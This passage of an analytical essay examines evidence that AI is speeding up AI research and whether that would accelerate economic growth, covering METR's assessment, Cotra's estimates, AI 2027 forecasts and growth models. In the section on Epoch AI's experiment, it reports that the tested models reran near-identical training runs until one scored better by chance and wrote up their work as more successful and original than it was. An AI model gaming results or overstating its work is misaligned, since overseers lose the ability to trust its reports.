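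The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The constant *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A computer jointly finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

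Saturated benchmarks make the index less reliable. If *a* is 0.1, raising a score from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, while raising it from 97% to 98% corresponds to about 4 points. At high scores, a few badly written questions can therefore shift the index by as much as months of progress would. METR warned that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

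The index also gives little information about how well models do work that is hard to specify. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

A doubling of the rate could be an ordinary structural break without feedback, like the one reasoning models brought in 2024. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. In 2024, nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration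 to help from AI, because the models were not good enough.

The data could also reflect a one-time jump in level. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first version of Mythos, suggests that extra compute could explain part of the gain. If so, progress might return to a slower pace afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data well.

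Unreleased models provide some evidence that recent progress is more than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that scores for the newer internal models keep rising too steeply for that. However, this evidence consists of only a few data points from the company's own index.

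The size of the new rate also counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic's index is now rising about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading. Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year for the best models from all companies since reasoning models appeared. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as reasoning training alone would suggest. The scales may not be comparable, though, because Anthropic could be optimising for the tests in its own version of the index.

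The evidence for the acceleration is therefore fairly good, at least on benchmarks. It is plausible that AI caused most of it, but this is much less certain, because the public evidence is consistent with several causes and METR's reasons for preferring one are mostly confidential.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If METR's assessment is right, AI must be helping each human researcher by a factor of about ten, according to a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra is a METR researcher but did not work on the assessment.

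The first step separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the software uses that compute. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute". Because they multiply, their growth rates (in logarithms) add up:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of training compute

Suppose training compute and software each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress has tripled. If software used to contribute two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six with compute unchanged raises software's contribution from two to five, making its progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up in software progress at 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range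 to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step concerns experiments. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone does not speed up software progress by the same amount. Cotra uses a simple Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

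If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the rate of progress takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much.

The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. After several months of faster progress, researchers will have used up more of the easy improvements than they otherwise would have, so they need still more labour to keep the same pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate their work.

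The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour had two-thirds of the weight instead of half, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress would need about 4 times the labour, and about 16 times if it had one-third. The starting figure matters as much. If AI has sped up overall progress by only 1.4 times, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2.

Direct estimates of the labour speed-up differ even more:

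| Estimate | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| METR's study of software developers, February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 times |
| Cotra's calculation, November 2026 | About 10 times |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | About 12 times |

METR thought its February result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that sometimes barred them from using it. But the staff figures could easily be too high. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the April survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and judged a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely at that time. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates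 the productivity gain.

Cotra notes that the staff's twelvefold figure agrees surprisingly well with her tenfold one. This agreement is some support, but it could also result from optimistic staff and an overestimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Why research needs more and more effort

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured diminishing returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The steady exponential trend had hidden this increase in effort. Across the US economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

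Progress became harder at very different rates in these two cases. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, so an 18-fold increase in effort means each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. In the wider economy, effort had to double while income per person rose by roughly 30%. Nobody knows which case AI software resembles more.

Suppose software efficiency used to double every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. By Cotra's second step, that takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as much labour. Suppose also that the usual growth in staff and computers would have been just enough to sustain the old pace. If each doubling in efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last, the required labour speed-up rises from 6.25 to about 10 after three months and 50 after a year. If AI software is like chips, it rises only to about 9.5 after a year.

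Faster AI progress can sustain itself if the resulting models add enough research labour. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson divides this feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He asks whether the loop could accelerate progress even if the amount of compute stayed fixed.

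If a company's research labour quadruples each time its software doubles in efficiency, its total research effort doubles under Cotra's weights. If the next doubling in efficiency then requires twice the effort of the last one, it takes the same amount of time. If each doubling requires less than twice the effort of the one before, progress speeds up. If each requires more, progress slows down, even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

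Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen all three links. The first looks much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. On the second, he argues that doubling progress without faster growth in compute means compute was not already a tight bottleneck, though it could still become one later. The third looks only slightly stronger. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but says that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way".

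*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

### Three extrapolations from one year of data

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as would have taken about two years at the earlier rate. A forecaster can extrapolate from this in at least three ways. The old rate might return, the new rate might hold, or the rate might double again every year. The table shows future progress under each assumption, measured in years at the old rate.

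| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old rate returns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| The new rate holds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| The rate doubles every year | 4 | 12 | 28 | About 4 million |

The last figure is absurd. Like the infinite populations in earlier forecasts, it shows only that the rule must fail at some point. The rule could still hold for two or three years, which might be long enough to transform the technology.

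Each row has a reasonable case behind it. The old rate could return if the acceleration came from a one-off improvement. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, observed that the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using so much of their compute for the new kind of training that they could no longer expand it as quickly.

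Holding the new rate constant is a stronger assumption than it appears, even though it is the middle option and resembles the two straight lines that best fitted Epoch AI's data. Because research has diminishing returns, a constant faster rate requires the help from AI to keep growing, by just enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The third row assumes that this help grows by considerably more.

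The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, applied several such methods to METR's findings. Its forecasts concern the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, obtained these dates:

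| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent rate of progress held constant | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Full model with feedback, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model predicted a later date when it was restricted further, to runs in which AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026. The close agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they depend on overlapping evidence from one company and on judgements about how capable an AI researcher must be.

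### How far the forecasts have moved

*AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later, including a move to later dates in December 2025, when it introduced a new model. The table shows subsequent median forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, for when the "Automated Coder" will arrive. A leading company with this AI would sooner give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

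| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median moved about two years closer in eight months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the first shift. The length of task that models could complete was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A new model also impressed him, and he reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. With a four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

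A simpler method from August shows why such forecasts move so much. It subtracts one from the speed-up that AI gives to coding and assumes that the result, the gain, doubles at regular intervals. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Kokotajlo's inputs as a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20 times. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

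If the current speed-up were 4 times, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the same calculation would give September 2027. If it were 1.04 times, the lowest figure from METR's study, the date would be spring 2030. The two dates are two and a half years apart, though both assume that growth stays exponential.

Their full forecasts did reflect much of this uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Someone planning for 2046 would have learned more from that range than from the median.

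In November the group shortened its forecasts again. It combined METR's acceleration with the 80% share due to AI and estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4% in the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions. Everyone who wrote the update now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously seen only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

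A result to which a model gave such a low probability is good reason to doubt the model, and some reason to doubt the measurement. If the acceleration were 1.3 times, which would not have surprised METR, and AI caused 80% of it, AI would have sped up progress by 1.24 times. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for this year.

Others who accept most of METR's findings have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration can shift the date by a lot. In February, METR researcher Thomas Kwa had published a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that projected 99% automation of AI research in around 2032.

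Progress on most numerical measures has been slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that these measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75% as more data came in. Scores on one coding benchmark reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with the predicted 85%, though OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, but by November 2026, according to the group's reading of METR, it was five months ahead of the scenario.

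These grades are a reason not to treat *AI 2027* as a timetable. But a forecast of no acceleration would have scored much worse, and progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would delay its events by only a year or two. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing predictions precise enough to grade, since Muehlhauser found that most earlier long-range forecasters had not.

### Evidence that AI cannot yet do the research

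Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind attributes faster progress to AI. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's contribution to improving later AI was a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). But he has reasons to sound optimistic, because his company competes for customers and staff, and tests of whether AI can do research on its own have had much poorer results.

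*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results alone.

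OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for the fact that its technique slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the work look more successful and original than it was. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but did not match it.

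In another test, AI agents had six days to work on the central questions from two unpublished research papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were slow to abandon approaches that had failed.

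These tests involved only three research problems, and the models worked alone. Inside a company, people choose the problems, notice bad results and redirect the work, so AI could greatly speed up research without being able to finish a project by itself. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

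However, the failures make a tenfold speed-up of human researchers harder to believe. If people must still do a fixed share of the original work at their old speed, the overall speed-up cannot exceed one divided by that share. Even if AI did the rest instantly, a tenfold speed-up would require cutting the human share to a tenth or less, including the time spent choosing ideas and checking the models' results.

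## Whether faster technology makes the whole world change faster

AI models could improve twice as fast without the rest of the economy growing any faster. AI research mainly needs computers and ideas, while most of what people buy also depends on materials, buildings, physical work and the consent of customers and regulators. The argument that the whole economy would speed up has four premises:

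1. Machines become able to do most of the work that people do.
2. Investment can multiply these machines, so more output pays for more workers, who produce more output and more ideas.
3. No slow input holds back the total.
4. Firms, customers and governments adopt the results.

If all four hold, the world economy could grow about ten times as fast as it does now, possibly within twenty years.

### The growth model behind the argument

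Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI could remove the main limit on growth through investment, which is the supply of workers. A standard formula for output shows this limit:

*Y* = *AK*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is about one third. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines. In Davidson's example, extra laptops stop adding to output once nobody is left to use them.

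Now suppose that machines can do every job. Investment can then build workers as well as tools, and the formula shrinks to *Y* = *AK*, where *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share *δ* of capital wears out each year, then with *A* constant the economy grows at this rate:

growth = *sA* − *δ*

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that the United States invests 20% of its output (*s*), that 5% of its capital wears out each year (*δ*), and that each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. Growth is then 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Replacing people with machines that cost as much would therefore not raise growth by itself. But if machines produced twice as much for their cost, growth would rise to 11% a year and stay there. For 30% growth, each dollar of capital would have to produce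 $1.75 a year, a little over four times as much as now.

Machines could also do the research that improves technology. More output would pay for more research, which would raise *A* and speed up growth again. This would restore the feedback that ended when families stopped having more children as they got richer. Davidson found that growth accelerates in many such models even if ideas keep getting harder to find, because research effort grows with output.

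Automating a fixed set of tasks would boost growth only temporarily. Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of work, including production, research and the introduction of new technology.

In 2021 he put the chance of developing such AI in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying the two gave a more than 10% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year at some point this century. He also thought stagnation was highly plausible. Economic data showed no sign that growth was about to take off, which he took as evidence against explosive growth in the following twenty years.

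Much has changed since 2021, mainly the evidence about AI. In 2023, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu, already gave even odds of explosive growth, well above Davidson's minimum of 10%. Someone who now thinks sufficiently advanced AI is 80% likely, but keeps Davidson's one-in-three chance that it would cause explosive growth, gets an overall probability of 27%. To get a much higher figure, they would also have to be more confident that such AI would speed up growth that much.

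### Can machines do most of the work?

The first premise covers far more than the AI research that companies are now automating. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a house during a renovation or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups how far AI would get by the end of 2030. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at the same cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the "slow" scenario, it remains a capable assistant.

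On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave the rapid scenario 13%. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so these estimates do not reflect later progress. A separate panel in February already gave the rapid scenario a higher probability.

A plan that runs to 2046 also extends sixteen years beyond these scenarios. The first premise could easily not yet hold in 2030 but still hold for most of the plan's twenty years.

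### Can investment multiply the machines?

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes chips and electricity, and physical work takes robots. In 2025, five large US technology companies spent about $448 billion on capital investments, or roughly 1.5% of US output. Total US investment is about 20% of output, so spending on machines that can do people's jobs could grow much larger if those machines are profitable.

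Economists expect this expansion to slow. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for AI's share of US electricity use rises from 1% in 2024 to 7.4% in 2030, or by about 40% a year, and then takes twenty years to double to 15%. Chips may do more work per unit of electricity by then, but the forecast still implies that the machine workforce will grow much more slowly after 2030 than before.

Critics who cite physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits would allow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* raises this objection to several of the dozen arguments it reviews. Land and energy are finite, but that alone doesn't show whether they would hold growth to 5% or 50% over the next twenty years. Davidson points out that some businesses already grow by 30% a year under human management, and that bacteria populations can double in minutes. These examples show that fast growth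 is physically possible, though a business can buy supplies from a larger economy, which the world as a whole can't do.

Even some economists who doubt that growth will explode accept that this mechanism works in theory. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) derive a short-term growth explosion from an ordinary textbook model with innocuous-looking assumptions, but they question the conditions the model assumes.

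### How slow tasks limit the whole

As in AI research, the part of a process that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole process can get. If AI makes 90 days of a 100-day process instantaneous, the other 10 days remain, so the process is only ten times as fast. If AI makes those 90 days of work ten times as fast, the process takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is only about 5.3 times as fast.

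Baumol's effect places a similar limit on the whole economy. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products become cheaper, and people may spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on industries that improve slowly, such as care and live performance. Suppose output grows by 30% a year in automated industries and 2% elsewhere. If people spend half their money on each, the economy grows by 16% a year. If the automated share of spending falls to a tenth, growth drops to 4.8%, even though the automated industries are still growing by 30%.

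Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and calculate how tightly they hold back output. Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Each task adds a term to a sum, and total output is that sum raised to the power −*σ*/(1 − *σ*). Because the power is negative, a smaller sum means more output.
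2. A task's share of the sum equals its share of spending. If AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, their terms fall to zero. If those tasks had a share *s* of spending, the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old value.
3. Output therefore grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*).

The table shows this factor for different shares of the economy.

| Share of spending on tasks that become infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
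|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (roughly all mental work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means infinitely productive mental work would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.5, the formula gives the same tenfold limit as the 100-day process. At 0.75, the limit is so high that it would hardly matter within twenty years.

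These figures also assume that nobody changes jobs. If mental workers earn the same as other workers, and all of them move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs doubles. With *σ* at 0.3, output then rises by about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining on that scale would be slow and incomplete, so the true figure should lie between the two.

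An economy with a limit on its total growth could still grow very fast for a time. If it can become at most ten times larger, it could grow by 30% a year for almost nine years before reaching the limit. With a limit of 2.7 times, it could do so for less than four years. In both cases, growth would slow again unless people found ways to automate the remaining tasks.

### Two simulations with very different dates

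Jones and Tonetti built a model in which new ideas automate more tasks, including research tasks. They ran it with two sets of assumptions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, when machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they performed. Annual growth in income per person then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. By 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

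In the second scenario, machines across the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machines' rate of improvement exceeded people's by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The waiting-time formula for hyperbolic growth would have put that point about 23 years after the model's start in 2020, so weak links delay it by nearly two decades.

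Neither simulation is a forecast. The first relies on what its authors call a "heroic" measurement, for which they asked ChatGPT to estimate when each task on a long list was automated. If automation actually happened half as fast as estimated, machines' historical advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The second simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, while total US output grew by only about 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025.

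*Explosive growth from AI automation* had asked for objections with numbers attached, and this is one. But its slow growth result assumes that AI resembles earlier automation, which is the main point in dispute. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation sooner than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040.

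### Bottlenecks in science and medicine

Scientists already report a bottleneck of this kind. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

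Scientists who saved seven hours of a forty-hour week and spent them on more of the same work would get about 1.2 times as much done. A growing backlog of untested ideas suggests that testing has not yet sped up as much as producing ideas has. Research has not necessarily slowed down, and laboratories may be testing better ideas than before.

Drug development has a longer delay. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in the final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Faster drug design cannot shorten the time doctors need to follow patients to see whether their lungs get worse.

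Clinical trials limit how quickly each drug reaches patients more than they limit how many drugs do. Companies can run many trials at once, and better candidates would fail less often. If three drugs in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, although each would take just as long. A fixed ten-year delay can therefore postpone faster progress for half of a twenty-year plan without reducing it afterwards.

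### How long adoption takes

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI adoption will be slow. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can happen quickly, but they expect adoption to take decades because it depends on how fast people and institutions change.

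Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around many small motors, and the large gains took about forty years to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

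Firms' ability to use AI also varies. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes an OECD study of companies in 15 countries. The study found that large firms and those with skilled staff were more likely to adopt advanced technology. Firms that used AI were often more productive, partly because they already had better staff and equipment.

One reply is that AI could do much of the adapting. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system that works like a remote employee could learn a firm's procedures and suggest better ones. Nearly half of the scientists in the 2026 survey already used AI every day, which is fast adoption for a new tool. However, a person can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, while changing how a hospital or a court works requires many people to agree.

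Another reply, from Davidson, is that there would be huge incentives to remove obstacles to growth, and that one country doing so would be enough. Suppose a country with 5% of the world's output grows by 30% a year while the rest grows by 3%. After ten years it produces 35% of world output, and the world economy is growing by about 12% a year. After twenty years it produces 85%, and world growth has reached 26%. The country would need energy, materials and customers on an enormous scale, but the example shows that slow adoption elsewhere would delay explosive growth more than prevent it.

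That delay greatly affects the growth rate. If AI eventually makes the economy ten times larger, growth averages 16.6% a year if the change takes fifteen years and 5.9% if it takes forty. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the timing even if AI changes the economy as much as its most enthusiastic supporters expect.

Moll and Imas add that someone must be able to buy the output, a condition that growth models often leave out. If AI replaces many workers and their incomes fall, firms may have little reason to invest in producing more. Governments could respond by redistributing income, but they would have to do it quickly.

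### What economists and forecasters expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed recent evidence on economists' views. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The table shows their median forecasts for annual growth in US output, first with everything taken into account and then assuming the rapid scenario.

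| | Late 2020s, overall | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s, overall | Late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects economic growth of only 3.5% two decades later. In that case, the typical economist sees a 10% chance of growth above 7% and the typical AI expert sees the same chance of growth above 9.3%, but both growth rates are far below 30%.

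Davidson found an earlier survey in which every expert was at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He gave it limited weight, partly because nobody had asked those experts to consider advanced AI. Karger and colleagues did ask their respondents to consider it, and the forecasts rose by only about one percentage point. Their respondents may still have been too attached to the recent past, since their survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions.

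Other recent estimates range more widely:

- In an October 2026 *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, which 冷眸 reports, 54% expected AI to bring significant growth to many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years. The figure measures agreement, and does not say how large the gains would be.
- Moll and Imas suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that period.
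- In simulations for 2025 to 2045 by RAND, a US research organisation, embracing AI agents makes the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to 3% growth, that would make the economy 3.7 times its original size after twenty years instead of 1.8 times.
- Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describe three paths to 2030 without giving their probabilities. AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth in the modest scenario, while growth reaches 15.4% a year in the extreme one. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model assumes someone can buy everything the economy produces.

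Some of the people who disagree have bet money on it. Moll has bet that US output per person will not rise by 15% in any year through 2033. The economist Arnold Kling understands the odds to be four to one against such a rise, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). At those odds, betting on the rise makes sense only for someone who thinks its chance is above one in five.

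### Large changes without fast growth

Employment and the distribution of wealth could change quickly even if output grows slowly. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the economy to grow by 3.5% a year, which is slower than its average between 1951 and 1973. Yet they expect the share of US adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

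Weak links can also make harm spread faster than benefits. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that nearly all the weak links must be automated before growth speeds up, but that breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI system that is superhuman at programming might add little to total output, yet help an attacker disable the financial system.

### Where the disagreement lies

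People who forecast very different rates of economic growth often agree about AI's capabilities. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely optimistic about them, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones expects those capabilities to keep growing very rapidly. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap in growth forecasts largely to weak links.

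Karger and colleagues tried to measure why economists disagree about growth in 2030 by splitting the total variance in their forecasts into parts. About 80% was each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%.

The second figure is so small partly because these economists think rapid AI would make little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid AI raises growth from 2.5% to 3.3%, moving from a 6.7% chance to a 20% chance raises expected growth by only 0.1 percentage points. For someone who thinks rapid AI would bring 30% growth, the same move raises it by almost four points. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that the dispute was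 mainly about AI's capabilities, and that may well be true among people who already expect the economy to respond strongly.

So the third and fourth premises matter most to economists. When they explained why such powerful technology would add so little to growth, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing it to the adoption of electricity, cars and personal computers. Over a twenty-year horizon, most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise. Precedent is also hardest to apply to that premise, because none of those earlier technologies could help with its own adoption.

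## Why change beyond familiar scales is hard to imagine

Economists' modest growth forecasts for powerful AI rest mainly on slow adoption. But forecasts can also be too cautious because very large changes are hard to imagine, and this can happen in three ways:

- People underestimate how much steady growth adds up to over many years.
- The units they use to measure change fit today's goods and activities, and may not fit those of the future.
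- Some of the ideas that will shape the future don't exist yet.

Psychologists can often correct an underestimate by describing growth differently, but no description can supply an idea that nobody has had.

### Misjudging how fast things grow

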